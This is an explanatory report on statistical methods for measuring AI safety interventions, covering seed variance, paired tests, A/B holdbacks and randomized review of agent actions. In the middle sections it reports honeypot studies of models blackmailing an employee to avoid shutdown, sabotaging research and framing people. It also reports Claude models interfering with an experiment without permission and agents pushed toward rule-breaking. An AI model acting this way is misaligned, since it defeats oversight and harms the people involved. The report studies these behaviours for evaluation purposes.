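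The developer would need about 17 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference. More test cases would make each model's score more precise, but they wouldn't show how the next training run would turn out. The 14-point effect of further training is much clearer, because all three control models did far better than the original.

### How much training runs vary

Real training runs can vary by more than this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek and found that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three runs that differed only in their random seed. That was more than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. Confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so confirming an effect of 3.2 points would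 take about 40.

Some outcomes hardly varied. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, so a single run might have been enough to test which language they reasoned in. The number of runs needed depends on the outcome, and a developer can estimate it by repeating one condition before testing anything else.

Safety scores also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. This variation didn't change the study's main finding, because further training made every model much more harmful than its starting point.

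Chang, Kuo and colleagues estimated where such variation comes from. The mixture of pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the particular pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the examples in the later training explained 19%. These shares have wide uncertainty intervals and come from models far smaller than commercial ones. They also suggest that a test starting from one checkpoint is limited, because the safety data might work less well on a model from another pretraining run.

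Repeated training is expensive, so researchers often look for a substitute. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a safety-training method, generated five sets of answers from the same trained model because its budget didn't allow training every model repeatedly. The paper acknowledges that this measures variation in answers but not in training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score changes between the last few checkpoints of a run. This takes little compute and can expose an unstable score, but all those checkpoints share one seed.

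### *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic published an unusually detailed set of such experiments in May 2026. They concern *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In the best-known test, the model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him.

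In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained these models before it published the blackmail test, so their pretraining data couldn't have included any discussion of the published test.

The first experiments used Sonnet 4 and measured its average misalignment rate across three honeypot tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for crimes. The researchers generated thousands of similar honeypots, let the model respond, and kept the responses in which it did nothing wrong. Training on about 10,000 of these responses lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

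Next, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the responses, such as to think carefully about its role and respect human decisions. They removed the instruction before training. The responses now explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%. A larger set lowered it to about 1%.

They also built a dataset that looked much less like the test. In this "difficult advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data.

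| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, responses written without an extra instruction | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written with the best instruction | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
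| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | Not stated | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | Not stated | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues call the honeypot data without an extra instruction their control. Comparing against it shows that training on acceptable responses accounts for 7 points of the fall from 22% to 3%, and improving those responses accounts for the other 12. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the 12 points.

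This control also contains examples of good behavior in situations like the test, so the experiment can't measure how much of the 7 points would have come from training on ordinary conversations.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence in the post that the content of the responses mattered. A model trained on difficult advice without the final rewriting still misbehaved 19% of the time, so more training on advice conversations had little effect by itself. The rewriting accounts for 18 of the 21 points between the original model and the best one.

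The researchers don't say how many times they trained each model. A gap of 18 points is probably too large to be variation between runs, but the gap between 22% and 19% could easily be. They also used the same tests to choose the best of eight instructions, so the 3% is probably slightly too low.

Another set of experiments started from a base model and added documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. All the models then had the same general chat training. The blackmail rate was 65% without the added documents and 19% with a large, carefully built collection of them. The rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to about 350 million tokens.

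The model without the documents also had less training overall, and a larger collection of documents adds both relevant content and more training. Ordinary documents seem unlikely to have had the same effect, but testing that would require a model trained on an equal amount of unrelated text.

The researchers then checked whether the benefit survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. They gave four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning. One had previously received only general chat training, and another had received that training and also been trained on the constitutional documents, so comparing these two isolates the documents' effect. The other two had been trained on the documents and different chat data. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout.

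### Training close to the test

Training on honeypots lowered the misalignment rate on similar tests but didn't improve the results of a broader, held-out automated audit. The model trained on difficult advice did best on an older version of that audit, although its training data were much less like the honeypot tests. If Anthropic had measured only blackmail, sabotage and framing, the two methods would have looked equally good.

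When a developer trains on cases close to a test, the score falls, but it becomes a poor measure of behavior elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but risky when the test stands for a much broader failure.

The controlled experiments are much better evidence than the perfect scores of every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, contrasts those scores with a blackmail rate of up to 96% for earlier models. The 96% is the rate for Claude Opus 4, so it isn't the baseline for the experiments on Sonnet 4.

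This comparison is between releases, and Anthropic also changed other training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards over the same period. Models pretrained after the test became public may have had text about it in their training data, and evaluation awareness could also lower the score.

The timing is also a problem, because the run of perfect scores began with Haiku 4.5, before Anthropic started applying the post's methods to its released models with Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the honeypots themselves, so the first perfect score came from a model trained on cases close to the test. Sonnet 4.5 came close to a perfect score of zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

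A perfect score on one test also doesn't rule out other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13, though both told the team. No Claude model interfered secretly.

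These results don't show whether Claude models are improving. The researchers designed the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5, and they warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also didn't run it on Opus 4, so they have no earlier figure to compare with.

### Counting the cases that change

When two models answer the same prompts, researchers can compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose an old model fails on 50 of 500 prompts and a new one fails on 40. The new model may have fixed 12 failures and introduced 2, or fixed 40 and introduced 30. The totals are the same, but in the second situation 30 of the new model's 40 failures are ones the old model didn't have.

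*McNemar's test* uses this information. As *Scam2Prompt* (2025) explains in a comparison of model safety, the test counts only the cases on which the two models differ. If b cases go from fail to pass and c go from pass to fail, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If there is no real difference, each changed case is equally likely to go either way, and z is usually between −2 and 2. When few cases change, researchers can calculate the exact probability as they would for coin tosses. For 12 fixed failures and 2 new ones, a result at least this uneven has a probability of about 0.01. For 40 fixed and 30 new, it is about 0.28. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.27 for both.

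*SafeStart* (2026) used this test to measure what happens to safety when a model runs with fewer of its specialized parts, called experts, to save computation. Cutting the experts from eight to four doubled the success rate of attacks, from 1.27% to 2.54%. But only ten cases changed, eight for the worse and two for the better, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 10.9% of the time. With two experts, 147 cases got worse and 4 got better, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The study also reran the original model with the prompts in a different order, which shows how much the results vary without any change to the model.

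Pairing also makes a test more sensitive, because it removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, where two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different without pairing, and by about 8 with it. If the researchers also average each model's results over many answers to every question, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

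Comparing only one answer per question from each model can miss real changes and show unreliable ones. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two versions of a Llama model on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it had reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Comparing one answer per question missed 42% of these reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

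Studies also define the rate of new failures differently. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) divides by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old model got right. In the example with 30 new failures, the rates would be 6% and 6.7%. The difference would be much larger if the old model had failed most of the test.

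Retraining alone changes a model's answers in many cases. When Xie and colleagues retrained an older language model with only a different seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases on four tasks went from right to wrong, although overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The safety data therefore may not be the cause of new failures in a treated model. Comparing two control runs shows how many new failures to expect from retraining alone.

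For the same reason, a significant McNemar result shows that two particular models differ, but not that the safety data caused the difference. In the worked example, comparing the 4% model with the 10% model on thousands of cases would give an extremely small p-value, but there would still be only three runs per condition.

### Choosing a checkpoint without using the final test

Training produces many checkpoints, and a developer has to choose one to release. If the developer tests them all and reports the best score, luck inflates the result, as it does when a developer picks the best of many candidate updates.

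In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured the error in 75 training runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. They split each test in half and picked the checkpoint with the best score on one half. That checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

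The error tends to grow with the number of candidates. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that builds predictive models automatically, found that choosing candidates by their test-set scores inflated accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. Even these small errors matter because many reported improvements are also small.

Safety research can have the same problem. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports some of its results at whichever stage of training had the highest combined safety score. Unless that stage was chosen using separate data, the scores are probably a little too favorable.

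Selecting checkpoints biases the comparison most when the selection process differs between the treated and control models. If a developer tries 30 checkpoints of the treated model and one of the control, only the treated score benefits from luck. The developer can select checkpoints for both models by the same rule, using prompts that are not in the final test, and then run that test once. It can also decide in advance to use the last checkpoint, which did about as well as the alternatives in the mathematics and common-sense experiments.

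### Running the old model on new cases

A developer that keeps the old checkpoint can still use it as a control after the new model launches. Each month, it can draw new cases and run both models on them, so that if users start asking harder questions, both models are tested on those questions.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study this design for models that make predictions about people. They compare an updated model with its frozen original on the same new cases to see whether updating narrowed the gap in error rates between two groups. They use simulations in which they know the true answer or can closely approximate it.

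The design controls for changes in the population, but the estimate can still be biased. The size of a gap can't be negative, so random error makes a true gap of zero look larger on average. In one example, the frozen model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 2,500 cases a month, the estimated increase averages only about 3 points because the frozen model's gap is overestimated. Averaging the estimates over ten months makes the result less variable but doesn't reduce the bias.

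In 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one standard method of calculating the interval to another raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but also the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. The data and the width of the intervals were the same. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that the gap had narrowed when it hadn't. A safety team that compares gaps, such as the difference in failure rates between English and other languages, could make the same mistake.

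In a long conversation, what a user writes in the fifth message depends on the new model's first four answers. Giving that conversation to the old model therefore doesn't show how the user would have responded to the old model's answers.

### *Aligning AI Teams*

Experiments are much cheaper when the intervention changes how people use a model instead of how they train it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make groups of AI agents act as safely as a single agent. They used five Claude models and ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times on two programming tasks.

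In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

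The baseline team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. Its safety score was lower than a single agent's by 59 points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The gaps for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 were about 1 and 5 points. In the other task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview (3 points) and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models.

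The researchers changed the baseline team in twelve ways. These included a group chat, several kinds of review, a safety document written by the manager, and a *safety lead*, a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Some of these changes mention safety in the instructions, so the researchers also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about safety. This helps separate the effect of team structure from the effect of reminding agents about safety.

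The table shows the estimated gains over the baseline team in the sepsis task, across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
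| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable intervention in both tasks. In the news task, it brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent, and Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind. Ordinary reviews and safety reviews didn't reliably help. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, a similar combination also worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

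Twelve interventions, five models and two tasks give 120 possible comparisons, and about six would look significant by chance if nothing worked. The combination's success across models and tasks is therefore more convincing than any single result.

The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that agents in a team take less responsibility for the whole program, and the last column of the table fits that view. But the researchers didn't control which teams tested their programs, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The AI model used to find these behaviors in the transcripts also had access to each program's final results, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

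The safety score in the sepsis test depends on only 28 patients with the condition, so each one counts for nearly 4 points, and repeating the runs doesn't add patients. Because the two goals conflicted, a higher safety score generally meant higher costs. The interventions made teams choose more as a single agent would, which is an improvement only if the single agent's choice was right.

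## Randomising part of a rollout

A developer can also create a control group among real users by letting chance decide who gets a change and who waits for it. On average, the two groups then contain the same mix of heavy users, teenagers, attackers and people in distress. They also live through the same weeks, with the same news and the same school terms. Trend, other events, regression to the mean and instrument change therefore affect both groups equally on average, and subtraction removes them:

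treated outcome − control outcome = true effect + chance

With other designs, researchers must argue that each of these rival explanations is small. Difference-in-differences, for example, assumes parallel trends, which random assignment makes true on average. Even if a company introduces a fix right after its worst week on record, randomising it keeps the comparison fair because both groups had the same bad week.

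The equation holds only if neither group affects the other and the company measures both in the same way. The company also has to count every user in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who leave. If analysts counted only people who kept using the product, a filter that drove away distressed users would seem to have made the remaining ones healthier. Harm per assigned user is a safer measure than harm per conversation, because a filter that annoys people may reduce the number of harmless conversations, which raises the harmful share.

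### Who or what to randomize

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) says that evaluators can randomise who gets access to an AI system, when they get it, and who is encouraged to use it. It adds that this is easier with digital products than with most public programmes, because the operator controls exactly who has access.

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, usually for days or weeks before a full launch. It could instead randomise conversations, which suits a filter that acts on one response at a time. But a user who meets a refusal may try again in a new conversation, and half of those attempts will land in the control group. This moves harm from the filtered group to the control group, so the filter looks better than it is. A warning that teaches people where to find help looks less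 effective than it is, because they remember it in their control conversations. ChatGPT's safety summaries carry information between conversations, so a test of them has to randomise users.

A *holdback* reverses the usual proportions. The company launches the change for nearly everyone and keeps a random 1% or so of users on the old version, often for months, which is long enough to see whether a novelty effect fades. Because the holdback is so small, even a little contact between the groups can badly distort the comparison. Suppose users make 100,000 harmful requests a month, 1,000 of them from the holdback, and a filter stops none of these requests but leads the other users to send 1% of theirs through holdback accounts. The holdback's count rises from 1,000 to 1,990, and the filter seems to have roughly halved the rate of harmful requests per user. The company should therefore not reveal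 which accounts are in the holdback.

With *randomly ordered rollout dates*, everyone eventually gets the change and chance decides the order. This suits organizations or regions whose members talk to each other, since colleagues then switch together. It adds little work if the company already planned to launch in stages, which is why an expert quoted in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called staged launches an underused opportunity. If managers choose the order, they may start where they expect the fewest problems, which would make the early and late groups different from the outset.

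Randomizing whole organizations or regions leaves fewer independent units. If a company divides six regions into three early and three late ones, there are only 20 possible divisions, so even the most lopsided result in either direction would arise by chance one time in ten. With many organizations of *m* users each, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of users in the same organization. With 500 users in each, a correlation of only 0.002 doubles the sample.

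The guidance illustrates the choice with an invented AI tool that flags possible fraud in grant applications. A department with many grant officers could randomize officers. With only 12, it could randomly choose six each day to use the tool. Over 20 working days, that gives 120 officer-days with the tool and 120 without (the guidance counts 60 of each, apparently a slip). It could also randomize individual applications. Randomizing by day or by application makes officers switch between two ways of working, which may confuse them. Officers may also learn from the tool what fraud looks like and spot it on days without the tool, which would make its effect look too small.

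Random encouragement is useful for optional features because nobody has to go without them. Suppose inviting randomly chosen users to turn on a safety feature raises the share who use it from 10% to 30%, and harmful conversations fall by 1 per 1,000 invited users. If the invitation reduces harm only by getting people to use the feature, then the feature prevents 1 divided by 0.20, or 5, harmful conversations per 1,000 users who turned it on because they were invited.

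### The sample size for a rare harm

Random assignment leaves chance as a possible explanation, and when the harm is rare it takes an enormous sample to rule chance out. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of conversations in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the intervention and p₂ the rate with it. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, z₂ is 0.84.

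Suppose a fix reduces harmful conversations from 2 to 1 per 100,000. Then

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million

conversations per group. The company would expect about 47 harmful ones in the control group and 23 or 24 in the treated group. These roughly 70 events do the statistical work. Detecting a halving takes about that many at any low rate, and a rarer harm simply takes longer to supply them. A smaller effect needs far more. To detect a fall from 2 to 1.6 per 100,000, the company would need about 17.7 million conversations per group and more than 600 events.

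These figures assume that harmful conversations are independent. If each affected user has three harmful conversations, the company needs three times as many conversations, because it has only a third as many separate cases.

A holdback needs more conversations overall but exposes fewer people to the old version. By the same formula, adapted for unequal groups, detecting the fall from 2 to 1 with a 1% holdback takes about 158 million conversations in total, including about 1.6 million in the holdback. A large chatbot could reach that total quickly, but a small one might never reach it.

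Imperfect detection increases these numbers. If a classifier catches a share s of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the difference between the groups shrinks from p₁ − p₂ to

(s − f)(p₁ − p₂)

and the false alarms add noise. With s at 80% and no false alarms, the equal-sized groups need about 2.9 million conversations each instead of 2.35 million. If the classifier also flags one harmless conversation in every 1,000, each group needs about 250 million. Almost everything it flags is then a false alarm, and random variation in the false alarms hides the small difference in real cases.

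Human review solves much of this problem. The classifier would flag about 3,000 conversations in each group of 2.9 million. If reviewers can reliably remove the false alarms, groups of that size are large enough again. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a conversation came from.

Random assignment doesn't prevent a misleading result if the classifier detects harmful responses at different rates in the two groups. Suppose the fix does nothing except make the model's harmful responses sound more caring, so that the classifier catches 60% of them instead of 80%. The measured rate of harmful responses would fall by 25%. Reviewing only flagged conversations wouldn't reveal this, so the company also needs to check a sample of those the classifier didn't flag.

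### GPT-5.1's online measurements

OpenAI published results from A/B tests in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1. The tests compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Kind of harm | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
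| Self-harm and suicide | No clear change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

OpenAI called these measurements "very early signal" and said their error bars were wide because undesired responses in sensitive situations are extremely rare and the A/B tests were relatively small. For example, with 200,000 conversations per group and the rates used above, a company would expect four harmful conversations in the control group and two in the treated group. With those counts, the 95% interval would run from a 95% reduction to a three-and-a-half-fold increase.

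Only one of the six results has high statistical confidence, and OpenAI doesn't define the term. If it means significance at the 5% level, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would reach it even if nothing had changed. The card gives no rates, sample sizes or intervals for the online tests, so readers can't judge how much harm is still consistent with the low-confidence results.

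The online results sometimes differed from the laboratory results. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the laboratory but better in real use, and GPT-5.1 Instant showed the same contrast on mental health. Both results can be right, because OpenAI typically runs its laboratory tests on very long conversations into which it has inserted bad responses from earlier models. These tests measure how well a model recovers when a conversation has gone wrong, which happens much less often in ordinary use.

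Even a precise A/B result would have reflected every difference between the two models, including GPT-5.1 Instant's more conversational style. To isolate the effect of the safety training, OpenAI would have had to randomise users between two versions of GPT-5.1 that differed only in that training.

Later cards give less detail about the online tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported seeing no increase in undesirable responses during "online experimentation" with GPT-5.3 Instant, which had done worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on laboratory tests of self-harm. It made a similar statement about GPT-5.5 Instant in May, adding mental health and emotional reliance, and another about GPT-5.6 Sol in August, despite that model's lower laboratory score on self-harm. None of the three cards gives figures for the online tests.

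A test can fail to show an increase because there was none or because the increase was too small to detect. If the real rate had tripled from 1 to 3 per 100,000, OpenAI would have needed about 785,000 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The laboratory tests of challenging prompts also leave out the safeguards around the model, which may catch some of its worse responses in real use. Publishing the smallest increase that the online data could rule out would make these statements much more informative.

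### Randomizing steps within an agent's task

An AI agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a company has to decide which of them a person or a stronger model should review. Past records can be misleading because, if reviewers mainly check actions that look risky, reviewed tasks will fail more often than others even if every review helps.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solve this by randomizing each review. Whenever the agent proposes an action of a type chosen in advance, the system records the proposal and everything that has happened so far, then effectively flips a coin. On heads, a reviewer checks the action before the agent carries it out. On tails, the agent goes ahead. The task then continues, with a new coin flip at the next such action. The effect of a review is

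b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | H = h]

where h is the history of the task up to that point, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the final outcomes with and without the review. In its simplest form, the estimate for a type of action is the success rate after reviewed proposals minus the success rate after unreviewed ones. Sawarni and colleagues also use predictions based on the history to reduce noise. Because they know the probability of each review, bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

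How much one review helps depends on whether later steps are also reviewed. Suppose a reviewer could catch the same fatal mistake at either of two steps. If nobody reviews the second step, reviewing the first raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%. If a coin flip decides whether the second step is reviewed, the task would succeed half the time without the first review, so the first review adds only 50 percentage points. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate three quantities: the effect of a review when later reviews remain random, its effect when no reviews follow, and the gain from always reviewing one type of action compared with never reviewing anything. The last two require extra assumptions about how effects vary with what has already happened in the rollout.

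The first test of the method used simulated customer service for a shop. Two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, each made 2,280 attempts at 228 tasks, and GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, reviewed the actions they proposed. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing both lookups and order changes helped. For Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details did help.

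The researchers then checked the third quantity directly. They ran 456 new tasks covering nine types of action, and in each task the reviewer checked every action of one type and no others. The direct results and the estimates from the original data were positive for all nine types, and their 95% intervals overlapped in every case. This supports reusing one randomized dataset to compare many review policies, at least for these tasks.

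In a second test, agents operated a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation actions raised its score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the one tool that constructs timestamps, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But Sawarni and colleagues report results for 49 overlapping groups of actions and don't adjust for the number of comparisons, so a few would probably look significant by chance. They treat such findings as candidates for a separate trial.

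The last experiment randomized the feedback that a coding agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash received after a failed attempt. The feedback was either neutral or encouraged the agent to break the rules. The harmful feedback raised rule-breaking by 9.4 percentage points when the agent had one attempt left and by 3.3 points after its first failure, but the intervals are too wide to be sure that these effects differ. The effect varied more clearly with the agent's progress. It was 5.7 points when the agent had nearly finished and 0.3 points when it was passing fewer than half of the tests.

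All three agents were relatively small models, and the researchers acknowledge that leading models may already find such benchmarks easy. The method assumes that one task doesn't affect another, which is reasonable in separate simulations but less so when agents share a database or a codebase. If a review in one task prevents an error that would have broken an unreviewed task, both tasks benefit and the measured effect of review is too small. Sharing a human reviewer can instead lead to an overestimate of how well reviewing every action would work, because a person who checks half the actions carefully may not check all of them as well.

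In real use, a company wouldn't want to decide by coin flip whether to review a dangerous action. The method works with any known probability between 0 and 1, so the company could review a random 90% of risky actions instead of half. It could also review every irreversible action, but then it couldn't measure from this data how much those reviews help.

### When the system changes during a trial

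Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about *human uplift studies*, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. The experts had worked on 16 such studies, 15 of them randomized. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Those samples may be large enough to measure performance on a task everyone attempts, but they are far too small to measure a harm that occurs a few times in 100,000 conversations.

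Several difficulties the experts described also apply to safety trials. One expert found that a model had begun refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update reaches both groups at once, the comparison between them can still be fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system. If the update reaches only one group, or reaches the groups at different times, the researchers can't separate its effect from the intervention's.

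Developers have an advantage because they control the updates. When they test a filter, they can give both groups all other changes on the same day. Safety training is harder to test because it is part of the model. The developer would have to run two models side by side and apply each later update to both. Otherwise, a comparison with the holdback group after six months would measure the combined effect of everything the developer had changed since the trial began.

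People in the control group can also get the intervention elsewhere. Participants in uplift studies can open another chatbot, and users in a holdback may do the same. If 20% of the control group's conversations effectively get the protection anyway, the control rate in the earlier example falls from 2 to 1.8 per 100,000, and the company needs about 3.4 million conversations per group instead of 2.35 million. Some experts monitored what participants used, kept the groups apart, or offered an amnesty to those who admitted breaking the rules. A company could hardly do most of this with millions of users, so it should estimate the leakage and allow for it in the sample size.

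The guidance recommends planning for change from the start, with quick evaluations as a system develops and a fuller one after launch. It also recommends that evaluators record which model they used and consider whether the result will still hold after the system or its users change.

### Withholding a safety improvement

A randomized trial deliberately leaves some people without a fix that the company believes protects them. Most participants won't know that they are in a trial. If the feature is meant to prevent suicide, someone could die while waiting for it. Anyone proposing a randomized trial has to answer this objection each time, and the usual replies are good only under certain conditions.

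The most persuasive reply is that some users will have to wait anyway. If there are only enough trained reviewers for a tenth of the accounts, a lottery causes no overall harm and is arguably fairer than serving the largest customers first. But a company can often switch on a software filter for everyone in an afternoon, and then there is no real shortage to justify a lottery. Even a real shortage doesn't justify one if the company could direct the protection to the people at greatest risk.

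The benefit may also be uncertain. The Camden hospital program looked helpful until its trial. A safety update can also do harm, for instance by making a model refuse to talk to people who need help. This reply becomes weaker as other evidence accumulates. OpenAI's own tests of its October 2025 update showed such a large gain on mental health that there was little doubt the update would help in ordinary use, though there was still real doubt about how much. There is even less doubt that a change will help when a company repairs a safeguard it had switched off by mistake.

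A trial can also be small and short. In the example with a 1% holdback, about 16 harmful conversations would occur that the fix could have prevented, compared with 23 or 24 in a trial with equal groups. If the company kept a useless fix when a better one could halve the harm, about 1,580 preventable harmful conversations would occur over the same amount of use. The comparison favors the trial only if the company would act on the result. If the company would keep the fix whatever the result, or if the trial is too short or too small to produce a clear result, the people in the holdback bear a risk for nothing.

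*Stopping rules*, which end a trial early if the results become clear, limit the harm further. The company has to set them in advance, because checking five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings it back to 5%. But rare harms accumulate slowly. Halfway through the trial with equal groups, the company would expect about 24 harmful conversations in one group and 12 in the other, which wouldn't meet the stricter threshold. Half of the preventable harm would already have happened by then. Stopping rules work much better for frequent outcomes, and a company may decide that no number of suicides is acceptable as a signal to stop.

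The guidance advises evaluators to consult an ethics committee while designing the trial, when it is easiest to change who waits and for how long. A company could exempt minors and anyone showing signs of crisis, but the result would not apply to them. It could also randomise users between two promising versions of a fix. No one would be left unprotected, and the company would learn which version works better, but not how much either one helps.

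## How far to trust each design, and when a simple comparison is enough

A company that can't randomize, or decides it shouldn't, has to use a weaker design and judge how wrong the answer might be. Researchers can measure that error for programs that have already had a randomized trial. In a *within-study comparison*, they keep the trial's treated group, replace its control group with people from elsewhere, and estimate the effect again using the weaker design. The difference between the two estimates shows how well that design worked.

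### A jobs program evaluated both ways

One of the first came from LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In the mid-1970s, an American program gave people with very poor job prospects 9 to 18 months of supported work and chose among qualified applicants by lottery. The table shows average yearly earnings, in 1982 dollars, for the women who took part and for two groups who didn't.

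| Group | 1975, before | 1979, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $895 | $4,670 | $3,775 |
| Applicants who lost the lottery | $877 | $3,819 | $2,942 |
| Similar women from a national survey | $937 | $1,602 | $665 |

The estimated effect in the trial is $851 a year, the difference in 1979 earnings between the first two groups. A before-and-after comparison of the trainees gives $3,775, more than four times as much. Women could apply only if they were unemployed and had worked little in the previous six months, so many applied when their earnings were unusually low and would have earned more later even without the training.

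The women in the survey group looked similar to the trainees, but they hadn't applied for a work program, and their earnings hardly recovered. They had been on welfare in 1975 and had no job in 1976, and their schooling and earlier earnings were close to the trainees', though they were about seven years older. Using them as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis gives an estimated effect of about $3,100 and removes little of the error. LaLonde pointed out that the estimates from this group passed the same checks as the trial's, so a researcher without the trial could hardly have known which to believe.

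For men, the trial's estimate was a gain of $886. Difference-in-differences with six survey groups gave estimates ranging from a loss of $1,637 to a gain of $1,714, so a researcher could have concluded that a helpful program did harm.

Errors this large matter for decisions. The program cost about $9,100 per woman. If the yearly gain lasted, it would match that cost in about two and a half years by the before-and-after figure, but in nearly eleven years by the trial's.

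### What brought the answers closer

Later results were more encouraging. Eight of twelve within-study comparisons from the decade before 2008 came reasonably close to the trial's result, and two more did so in some analyses but not others. The remaining two disagreed with the trial, and both used a weak comparison group. Only two of the twelve concerned job training.

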